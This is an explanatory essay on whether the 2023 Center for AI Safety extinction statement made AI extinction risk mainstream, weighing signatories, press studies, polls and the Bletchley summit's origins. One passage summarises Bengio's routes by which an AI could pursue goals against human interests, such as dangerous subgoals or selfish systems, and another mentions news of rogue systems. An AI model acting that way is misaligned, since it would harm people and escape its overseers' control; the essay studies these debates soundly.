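# Did the 2023 Center for AI Safety statement make AI extinction risk a mainstream topic?

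## What did the extinction statement say, and what is claimed for it?

The Statement on AI Risk is a single 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Its signatories include the two most cited computer scientists in the world and the heads of the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

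Extinction risk here means the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans. Specialists more often speak of existential risk, or x-risk, which also includes other irreversible catastrophes for humanity, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The statement used the narrower and blunter word "extinction". A few months earlier, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI. Supporters credit the statement with making extinction from AI a subject that ministers and newspapers could discuss seriously. They also credit it with preparing the way for the international AI summit at Bletchley Park that November, and for the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities.

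### Where it came from and who signed

The idea of a single sentence came from David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, who thought more people would agree to one sentence than to a long letter. He later explained his reasons to Canadian members of parliament, saying in testimony on openparliament.ca that the subject had been "taboo" for most of his career and that colleagues worried raising it would hurt their careers. He is not a neutral witness, since he set out to break the silence he describes. The taboo was also limited to the profession. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all publicly warned about advanced AI years before, but none of them needed AI reviewers to accept their papers or a computer science department to give them tenure.

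The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made the same diagnosis in the short text above the sentence on its *Statement on AI Risk* page. It acknowledged that people were already discussing many risks from AI, but said "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones. The organisers wanted to open up discussion and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

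Suppose a researcher privately worries about extinction but believes that her colleagues find the idea silly. It is then safest for her to say nothing. Her colleagues may be silent for the same reason, each reinforcing the others' mistake. An anonymous survey would tell her how many people agree with her, but it wouldn't name anyone she could point to, as a public list does. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, described the mistake to the New York Times in remarks that Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn* reprinted. He said that even people in AI believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when "many people privately would express concerns".

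The statement was hard to dismiss because of who signed it. The first names on the list were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and more than 100 professors of AI also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, along with professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. Less expected signatories included the singer Grimes. About 350 people had signed at the launch, and the Center's home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, now puts the number at over 700.

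DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that Yann LeCun of Meta, the third winner of that Turing Award, did not sign, and CAIS itself told reporters that Meta's leaders were missing. Andrew Ng, whose online courses taught machine learning to many working engineers, did not sign either. Both men regarded talk of extinction as a distraction from harms that people could already see. The list showed that many leading figures in the field took the risk seriously, but it did not show that the field agreed, and some later claims of an expert consensus overlook this.

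### What brevity bought, and what it cost

Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. People who think a letter's demand is wrong won't sign it, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter. The new statement was so short that Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, could quote all of it in passing.

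CAIS had trimmed the statement to make it acceptable to as many people as possible, according to The Verge's *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'* (2023), and Hendrycks said the organisers had not wanted to push a menu of 30 possible interventions. In a comment on *Statement on AI Extinction*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that announced the signatures, one supporter said they preferred the statement to the pause letter because a list restricted to public figures is quicker to verify and a very simple claim makes it easier to build a broad coalition.

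The fullest defence of the method comes from people who later tried to copy it. In *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, the pseudonymous campaigner Ishual and colleagues answer researchers who agreed with their text but would not sign it. They observe that nearly every expert has a favourite wording that few others share. Adding one person's special concern makes the text less acceptable to people with different priorities, and any change to a circulated draft means going back to everyone who approved the old version. They concede that a single sentence with ambiguous words is a poor tool for thinking, but say it can direct people to better sentences.

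The statement left out nearly all detail. DW's reporters complained on the day that it contained nothing on what the dangers were, how severe they might be, how to reduce them or who should do it. It gives no date and no probability, so a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and a person who puts it at one in two can both sign in good conscience. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They asked whether extinction from AI was as pressing as a pandemic still under way or the threat of nuclear war over Ukraine, which the statement gives no way to judge.

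It also gives no account of how AI would kill everyone. Shortly before the launch, CAIS had published a discussion of Bengio's views on AI risk, which DW summarised, but signatories did not have to accept any of them. Bengio saw four ways an AI could come to pursue goals that clash badly with human interests: a malicious person could give it a harmful task, its designers could specify a goal badly, it could adopt dangerous subgoals in pursuit of a harmless goal, or something like evolutionary pressure could favour selfish systems.

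On 1 June, two days after the statement's release, Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert who had signed it, wrote on his blog that the press coverage had surprised him. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he said in the post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He had read the ambiguous sentence as a comparison. He thought pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI belonged in the same category, and that asking for as much effort on AI as the world spends on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction", and said he should learn not to sign group statements.

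The stronger reading came from CAIS as well as from the newspaper headlines that Schneier quotes. CAIS headed its own press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which is much stronger than the statement's "alongside". Hendrycks went further still, telling Australia's ABC that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). The organisers thus publicised a stronger reading than the mild one they had got signatures for.

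Schneier's case somewhat weakens the statement as a count of people who believed AI could cause extinction. He is one signatory among hundreds, and there is no doubt about Hinton, who had left Google that year so that he could speak about his concerns. Still, the number of signatories is only an upper bound on how many of them thought extinction was a real possibility, and nobody knows how far below it the true figure lies. Schneier's case hardly reduced the statement's effect in getting people to talk about the subject, because the headlines used the word "extinction" whether or not every signatory had noticed it.

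### The Overton window

Supporters usually put their case in terms of the Overton window, the range of ideas that people in public life can voice without being dismissed as extreme. Joseph Overton, a senior vice-president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the concept in the mid-1990s. He needed to explain to potential donors how an organisation that neither contests elections nor casts votes can influence policy, according to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025). He arranged the possible policies on any issue along a line, from the least government interference to the most. At any moment, politicians can safely support only the policies within one stretch of that line, and those who step outside it risk a backlash from voters. Colleagues named the window after Overton following his death in 2003.

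The picture came with strategic advice for think tanks. Rebecca Brown explains on the University of Oxford's practical ethics blog that almost no politician will back a policy the public finds unacceptable, so a think tank wastes its effort by pushing one directly. It does better to work on the public debate until the policy stops sounding shocking.

CAIS had the same plan. On the day of the launch, the organisers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction* that they hoped to bring x-risk "further into the overton window". By December, CAIS was claiming more. It wrote in its review of the year, *AISN #28* (2023), that the statement had "placed AI extinction risk firmly within the Overton window". This version omitted the word "further", which had implied that others had already brought the topic partly into the window.

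The organisers also stretched Overton's idea, which he applied to policies, since the statement contains no policy. In CAIS's looser sense, the window has moved once a scientist can say that AI might kill everyone and still be respected, whereas Overton's sense requires that a minister can propose, for instance, a licence for training frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) without losing votes at the next election. The looser shift may well help bring about the stricter one, but a country could go for years with only the looser one.

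Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of technical staff at Anthropic, gave perhaps the neatest version of the supporters' claim. In a forum comment, he called the statement the most important on AI risk to date. He said that ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, had made it acceptable to say that AI could be very capable, and "the CAIS Statement brought in AI x-risk". He also reported that when he speaks to charities, business leaders or government officials, he almost always shows a slide with the full sentence and a selection of the names. This is an example of the common-knowledge mechanism, since the names lend the claim authority that the speaker alone could not. However, this is one person's account, and both he and his employer's chief executive signed the statement.

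In its review of the year, CAIS claimed that the statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders in the US and UK", and offered three pieces of evidence. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had responded that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". Jean-Pierre, when a reporter asked her about the statement, had replied that the country must mitigate the risks of AI in order to seize its opportunities. The president of the European Commission had quoted the sentence in full in her State of the Union address. These responses show that the statement reached the top of three governments, which most open letters don't do, but they are much weaker evidence of what anyone there thought. Jean-Pierre's answer, as CAIS quotes it, does not mention extinction and could have answered a question about almost any AI risk.

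### Four claims and how to check them

"It made extinction risk mainstream" bundles together at least four claims, and they can come apart:

- Experts and executives became able to say openly that AI might cause human extinction.
- The press covered the subject as a serious one.
- The public came to care about it. What counts here is salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the things people think about or call important. Agreement when a pollster asks is a different and much cheaper thing.
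- Governments acted on it.

The claim about experts is almost automatically true of the people who signed, because signing meant saying it openly. It is harder to establish whether people who never signed found it easier to speak afterwards. The other three claims do not follow from this one or from one another. A story can be on front pages for a week without making voters care about it, and a prime minister can act on the private advice of three scientists while the public is concerned about mortgages. CAIS's long list of newspapers that reported the statement is therefore good evidence of coverage but no evidence of salience.

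Each claim is also about cause, so it depends on what would have happened if CAIS had never published the statement. Nobody can observe that directly, but several kinds of evidence bear on it. The order of events is the easiest to check, and checking it catches real errors. In its newsletter a week after the launch, CAIS presented a new White House research plan, which called for work on existential risk, as a sign that the administration had changed its position. The administration may have done so, but the White House had released the plan on 23 May, a week before the statement came out.

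An explicit citation is stronger evidence. If a speech or official document quotes the statement, whoever wrote it had read the statement. But politicians quote things that support what they have already decided to do, so a citation proves reach and only suggests influence. The evidence of influence is stronger when records also show that a plan changed after the statement appeared.

Researchers can partly assess the statement's effect on the press and the public by comparing measurements from before and after it, provided they count or ask the same thing both times. CAIS's press release mentioned a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. That poll came before the statement, so it cannot show the statement's effect. If anything, it makes the supporters' case harder to prove, because a majority already shared the worry.

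The most serious difficulty is that the spring of 2023 offered many rival causes. ChatGPT was six months old, the pause letter had come out in March, and Hinton had left Google. In May alone, according to Vincent's report for the ABC, Altman and Hassabis had met President Biden at the White House, Altman had told Congress that the technology could "go quite wrong", and the G7 leaders had agreed on the need to discuss AI. The statement was timed to coincide with a meeting of American and European officials in Sweden, where AI regulation was already on the agenda. The alarm that moved several hundred experts to sign could have moved ministers at the same time, without either group influencing the other.

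A real change in what people can respectably say should also outlast the news coverage that started it, which usually fades within weeks. Hatfield-Dodds's slide is a small sign of such a lasting change. But persistence alone is weak evidence that the statement caused the change, because AI systems kept getting more capable every few months, and that would have kept people discussing the subject without any statement.

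## Did press coverage and public opinion change because of it?

### The spring of 2023

Newspapers had reported warnings of this kind long before the statement. In 2014 Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Elon Musk likened work on it to summoning a demon. Both remarks made headlines around the world, and the two men got more coverage in January 2015 when they signed an open letter on making AI safe. The attention soon faded, at a time when no AI system looked dangerous.

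In 2023 the warnings came every week or two, and more of them came from inside the field. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites two New York Times articles, in which the columnist Ezra Klein, on 12 March, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, on 24 March, wrote that a critical mass of AI experts saw a possible existential risk. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March, and the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter on 22 March. On 29 March TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about extinction from AI for about two decades. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, and he wanted AI development shut down. The next day a reporter asked the White House press secretary about this, and she laughed at the question.

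Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May. On 16 May, Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in his reply.

By 30 May the press had been reporting the idea for more than two months. Yet two weeks earlier, a senator had taken "extinction" to mean "unemployment", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had not corrected the mistake. The statement he then signed left much less room for that misunderstanding. It was new mainly because he signed it with his direct competitors, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. The three had visited Downing Street together the week before, but they had not signed a public warning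 that their own industry's product might kill everyone. Among those who had warned earlier, Hinton had already left his company and Yudkowsky had never worked for an AI company.

### News coverage

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the Times of India. The articles were published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although the figure given in the study's abstract is tenfold.

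To see how the content of the coverage changed, the researchers used software that labels each sentence with "semantic frames", which are standard situations with roles. For instance, it labels a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images as "Warning", with the artists as the speaker. Sentences about AI contained 37 such warnings before the launch and 845 after it. Much of the increase came from there being more articles, but the share of frames that were warnings also tripled. The proportion of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose less, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

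Two of the researchers then read 400 danger-related sentences, half from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Fraud, cheating and abuse accounted for much of the growth. Broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Extinction would often fall into that category, but so would many other threats. The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, stayed at about 1.9%.

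The articles in this study end on 31 May 2023, one day after the statement came out, so almost all of the shift towards danger happened before anyone outside the organisers' circle had read it. The final two days include some reporting on the statement, but too little to account for much of a six-month average. This weakens the claim that the statement turned the press towards AI risk in general. It is weaker evidence against a narrower claim about extinction coverage in serious newspapers, because the study excluded sites that require a subscription, including the New York Times and the Washington Post.

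Bruinsma and colleagues searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces about AI published from 2000 to 25 October 2023, almost five months after the statement. They found 318, of which 74 did more than mention AI in passing. Three Swedish-speaking academics classified these 74 by their core argument. They judged that 11 concerned a long-term risk (hypothetical or existential), 31 a short-term risk (a concrete, current problem) and 32 no risk. The number of articles rose steeply from January 2023, and most of the growth in articles about risk concerned short-term problems.

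Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 articles, but neither they nor computer scientists wrote any of the eleven on long-term risk. A single mathematician wrote four of those. One of the eleven accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, and it appeared on 18 February 2023, before the pause letter. A Swedish newspaper had therefore printed the extinction argument before the statement, while Swedish politicians were still not making it in print five months afterwards. The numbers are small, however, and politicians who came to think they could safely discuss extinction risk would not necessarily have written op-eds about it.

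Neither study can isolate the effect of the statement. Ryazanov and colleagues compare the half-years before and after ChatGPT's release, so their comparison captures everything that happened after November 2022, from school cheating scandals to Hinton's resignation. A fairer test would count the articles that mention AI and human extinction together, week by week from early March into the autumn. A spike at the end of May is practically certain, given how many newspapers ran the story. The weeks after it would be more informative, because they would show whether coverage settled at a higher level than the pause letter had already produced.

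### The Rethink Priorities polls

On 2 and 3 June 2023, three days after the launch, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation with an interest in AI risk, showed the statement to 2,407 American adults recruited through an online panel. It used a statistical model to adjust their answers to match the US population by age, education, party and other traits. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When it asked about support instead of agreement, the estimates were 58% for and 22% against.

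In a poll taken three days after the statement was published, 59% of Americans agreed with it after reading it. The poll can't show whether opinion had changed, because no earlier poll had asked about the statement, and the same share might have agreed in January.

Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities mattered more, and many of them objected to the statement's comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Fewer said that AI would not cause extinction (23.4%) or that it was not a threat yet (21.6%). Many of these respondents had the opposite complaint to Bruce Schneier's, and some might well have supported action on AI risk if the statement had been worded differently.

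One question allows a comparison over time. In mid-April, six weeks before the statement, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 adults how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI on themselves and society. When it asked again in June, the proportion answering "not at all" had fallen from 27% to 24%, and "a fair amount" had risen from 21% to 24%.

Jamie Elsey and David Moss, who wrote the June report, summed up the whole change with a measure called the probability of superiority. Imagine picking one American at random in early June and another in mid-April, and asking which of them worries more. If they worry equally, toss a coin. The measure is the chance that the June person wins:

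P(June > April) + ½ × P(June = April)

The result would be 50% if nothing had changed and 100% if everyone in June worried more than everyone in April. Elsey and Moss estimated 52%, with an uncertainty range that included no meaningful change and even a very slight fall in worry.

Those six weeks included Hinton's departure and Altman's testimony as well as the statement, so the 52% reflects all three. Unless something else was reducing worry at the same time, none of them had much effect on how much people worried day to day. The polls are an imperfect test, though. The April poll came after the pause letter, so some people may already have become worried. The June poll came so soon after the statement that it would miss any effect that spread slowly through conversation or repeated coverage. The question was also about the negative effects of AI in general, and a person could become convinced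 of the extinction risk without thinking about it every day.

Both polls also asked about extinction, but they used different scales and time periods, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to the statement. In April respondents chose from a verbal scale for questions covering the next 10 and 50 years, and Elsey and Moss recall that 66% of the population thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June respondents wrote down a percentage for extinction by 2100, and the average was 26%. That average is misleading because a minority gave very high numbers. Half the population would answer about 15% or less, the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% would say exactly zero.

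The April poll also bears on the theory behind the statement, that people privately worried about extinction and wrongly believed they were alone. Rethink Priorities asked respondents what share of Americans they thought would call extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, but only 9% gave that answer themselves. So the public, if anything, overestimated how many others were worried. The researchers note that some people may have hidden their own worry for fear of seeming unhinged, which would also make the guesses higher than the reported share. But taken at face value, the figures suggest that the silence CAIS wanted to break existed among experts, and that few people in the general public were hiding their worry.

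### Questions that pollsters asked more than once

Two polls by the polling company YouGov provide the best available test of the statement's effect on public fear of extinction. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". On 20 November, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question. The table shows these results alongside two other American series from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory and the Pew Research Center.

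| Answer | Last reading before the statement | First reading after it | Later readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov's question) | 46%, April 2023 | 43%, November 2023 | 37%, March 2025; 43%, June 2025 |
| Names AI, unprompted, among three likely causes of human extinction (the Observatory's question) | 12%, April 2023 | 15%, April 2024 | 24%, December 2025; 34%, 2026 |
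| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew's question) | 38%, 2022 | 52%, 2023 | 51%, 2024; 50%, 2025; 52%, June 2026 |

On YouGov's question, concern was slightly lower six months after the statement than two months before it. The fall is barely larger than chance would produce in a sample of 2,000, so concern probably changed little. YouGov took the April reading only twelve days after the pause letter, when concern may have been unusually high. That could hide a modest effect of the statement, but is unlikely to hide a large one. YouGov (2025) shows concern dipping and then returning to its November 2023 level, though its June survey had a margin of error of about four points.

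The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next hundred years, and counts how many mention AI, robots or computers. This is a better measure of salience because the question does not mention AI. But it is a rough measure, because with 300 respondents, the rise from 12% to 15% over the year that included the statement is a difference of nine people. The earlier rise, from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, came before the statement. By far the biggest gains came after 2024, and the Observatory's author suggests that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue systems may explain the latest jump.

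Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) contains the survey series most favorable to the supporters' case. General concern rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and stayed there for three years, which fits the lasting shift they describe. But GPT-4, the pause letter and most of the public's first experience of chatbots also came between those two readings. The question also does not mention extinction, and people worried about their jobs or their children's homework would also say they were more concerned than excited.

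Britain had a similar jump. YouGov (2023) asked Britons for up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% in 2023, and no other cause on the list gained. YouGov's article connects the rise with the statement and quotes Rishi Sunak's response to it. But the article says the rise happened over fifteen months, which dates the second poll to May 2023, so respondents may have answered before the statement came out. Even if they answered just afterwards, the rise could also reflect the release of ChatGPT, which came nine months after the first poll.

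The clearest later change in American opinion is a split between liberals and conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. It is hard to see how the May 2023 statement could have caused a change that came so much later and only among liberals.

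Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September during that month's surge of attention to AI risk, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, much higher than YouGov's 46%. But this is a single poll result and the question was worded differently, so the difference doesn't establish a trend.

### Agreeing is not the same as caring

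Polls can give very different impressions of public concern about AI depending on the question. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. That same month, Rethink Priorities estimated that 28% worried a fair amount or more about AI in daily life, and that only 4% would pick AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. YouGov also found that more people were concerned about at least four other possible causes of extinction than about AI.

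People who say they are "concerned" may mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they often worry about it. Only frequent worry is likely to change how people vote or what they ask of their representatives. The 59% who agreed with the statement were asked about the issue and only had to tick a box, so their agreement doesn't show that they often worry about it.

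*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case that the statement drew attention but did not make extinction risk a prominent public concern. It calls the statement the most successful effort so far at capturing public and media attention for the existential risk of AI. Yet it reports that searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low despite the statement, the pause letter and the Bletchley summit. Low search volume is limited evidence on its own, because someone who has just read about extinction on a front page has little need to search for the phrase. But searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero until then, rose in late August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots, so search data can evidently register a strong public reaction.

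A June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The researchers who ran it think the response to extinction risk is weak partly because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

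An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, to find out which would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

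Because this method forces a choice, some theme had to come last, and that message might still persuade people who heard it on its own. The researchers also have a position to promote. They work for two organisations concerned with AI's effects on society and for a campaign agency, and they argue in the paper that advocates should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Their ranking is still useful evidence about what moves ordinary Americans to act, but CAIS's stated aim was to make experts' concern visible, and it had not asked the public to sign petitions.

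Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research suggesting that elites and institutions largely determine policy on subjects that get little public attention. If so, a few hundred eminent signatories could have considerable influence on ministers.

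## Did it lead to the Bletchley summit and the AI safety institutes?

Britain is the best place to look for an effect on ministers. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the statement came out, Rishi Sunak announced the first global summit on AI safety. It met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and by the end of it Britain had the world's first AI safety institute. Governments rarely announce an international summit within eight days of a news story, so either the statement had an unusually strong effect on Sunak or he was already planning the summit when he read it.

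### What Britain had done before 30 May

British politicians had proposed a global AI summit and talked about human extinction from AI before 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, describes how a House of Lords committee proposed a summit in London in 2018. The committee wanted it to address the ethics of AI, and thought many of the hopes and fears about the technology were unrealistic. The following year Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly, apparently as a joke, whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". The summit did not happen by the committee's deadline of 2019, and Johnson's speech did not immediately change any policy.

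Sunak's first moves on AI were mostly about economic growth. In a White Paper at the end of March 2023, his ministers wrote that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. In April the government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the taskforce was meant to give Britain its own capabilities and to spread "safe and reliable" models through the economy. Adoption got at least as much attention as safety.

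The language used about AI's dangers changed during May 2023. On the 18th, Sunak promised "guardrails" for AI, and LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023) mentioned job losses and disinformation as the dangers. He then discussed AI with the other G7 leaders in Hiroshima. On 24 May he met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street. Their joint statement, published as the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed the risks they had discussed, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

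Downing Street had mentioned existential threats in an official document six days before CAIS published its statement. The phrase came at the end of a list in a short notice on a government website, so it can't have had nearly as much effect on the public as the statement did. But it bears on what moved Sunak, because he had already discussed the danger in person with three of the statement's most prominent signatories.

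### The eight days

When the statement appeared, Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters, as reported in STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, that people would be concerned by reports of an existential risk comparable to pandemics or nuclear war, and that he wanted to reassure them. To show that he was already dealing with it, he mentioned his meeting with the chief executives the week before and his talks at the G7.

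The UK government's 7 June announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, is the best documentary evidence that the statement influenced the summit. Its third paragraph says that "last week dozens of leading experts warned" that AI could endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons. This can only refer to the CAIS statement, although officials replaced "extinction" with the milder "endanger". The press release also presents the summit as building on the G7 talks and mentions the meeting with the chief executives.

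Some observers at the time thought the warnings had changed Sunak's mind. On the day of the announcement, Sanchez-Graells (2023) wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action, and cited CAIS. That was a reasonable inference from the order of public events, but outsiders did not know what Sunak had told his staff in May.

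The date of the announcement is also weaker evidence of the statement's influence than it seems. Sunak was in Washington to see President Biden, on a visit he had already mentioned when he responded to the statement. A British prime minister who wanted American backing for a summit would naturally announce it on that trip, whatever CAIS had published the week before.

### When did Sunak decide?

Sunak gave his account in 2026 in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Tools and Weapons, the podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He said "there was a particular moment that led to the summit", which was the visit by Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. They told him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected, and that political leaders needed to start thinking about the new risks. He said he thought it over that night and told his team the next day that they had to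 do something, and that AI needed its own summit. If he remembers correctly, he had the idea on 25 May, five days before the statement appeared.

Sunak's account has weaknesses. He gave it three years later, when he was a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, and it portrays Anthropic's chief executive favourably. Politicians also prefer to remember decisions as their own. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also traces the British institute to the Downing Street meeting, but its reporter had interviewed Sunak, so it adds little independent support. The joint statement of 24 May refers to Britain leading the international discussion but does not mention a summit.

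Other accounts, like his, date the idea to May and connect it with the executives' visit, but they disagree about whose idea it was. Ritchie and colleagues, citing an earlier news report, write that the three executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), two people with knowledge of the meeting recall that Sunak invited the executives to a summit while they were still in the room.

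TIME's account of the meeting is the only evidence that could greatly raise the statement's importance, but the timing is puzzling. Its sources said that Sunak surprised his three visitors by asking why they had signed a worrying declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. That description fits only the CAIS statement. None of the three had signed the pause letter, which in any case made a different argument. But CAIS published the statement on 30 May, six days after the meeting on 24 May.

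The informants, speaking well over a year later, probably mixed up two events that happened within a week of each other. They also recalled Sunak inviting his guests to a summit that, by his own account, he only thought of afterwards. Sunak could also have seen the statement early, though this is less likely. CAIS had circulated it privately to collect signatures before publication, and a copy could have reached Downing Street. If so, the statement might have shaped the conversation that Sunak credits with starting everything.

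Matt Clifford, the technology investor who represented Sunak in the summit preparations, gave a vaguer date. He told MPs that the prime minister decided on the summit "in the summer", in evidence published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Taken literally, this puts the decision after the statement, but Clifford was not giving exact dates. He also took up the job only in August, according to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023).

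So the idea of a summit probably came before the statement, although the evidence for this is people's memories and not a dated document. The statement could still have helped Sunak carry it out. He recalled on the podcast that some people in government doubted he could organise the first summit on the subject in only six months. A front-page warning from hundreds of experts could plausibly have helped him answer doubters in Whitehall, and perhaps in Washington too. But when Sunak explained how he overcame the scepticism, he did not mention the statement, and credited his own lobbying, his staff and Biden's early support.

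### Other reasons to hold a summit

Dragos Tudorache, who helped steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, credited the March pause letter, rather than the Center for AI Safety statement, with alarming the British. He told a reporter for ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after that letter. Before then, he said, "everyone was asleep at the wheel", in Parliament as well as in government. Tudorache was promoting a rival, stricter approach and did not witness the discussions in London. Still, members of parliament did take up the pause letter. Ritchie and colleagues describe the Conservative MP Damian Collins citing it in the Commons to argue for more active regulation.

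The dates fit his theory only loosely. The White Paper, which refused to regulate foundation models, came out a week after the pause letter. This doesn't refute him, because ministers had probably finished most of it by then. But Downing Street didn't mention existential threats until two months after the letter, and the executives' visit was much closer to that change.

Sunak also had advisers who knew the subject and did not need a public statement to learn what AI researchers feared. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) calls Nitarshan Rajkumar a leading figure behind the summit. By August 2024 he had spent two years as a policy adviser in the technology department and its predecessor, so he was there before ChatGPT came out. The UK government's *Henry De Zoete* page credits de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser in Downing Street, with leading the work on both the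 summit and the institute. Clifford told ChinaTalk that having Google DeepMind in London had made a big difference, because it gave British politicians access to Hassabis and his scientists.

A summit also suited Sunak politically. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* pointed out that after Brexit, Britain had no seat on the Trade and Technology Council, where Brussels and Washington discuss such matters. His party was unpopular, and he had to call an election by January 2025. ITPro Today reported that observers saw the summit as a bid for influence and investment. The announcement partly supports this view, because officials used it to boast that Brexit let Britain act faster and that the American company Palantir had chosen the country for its European headquarters.

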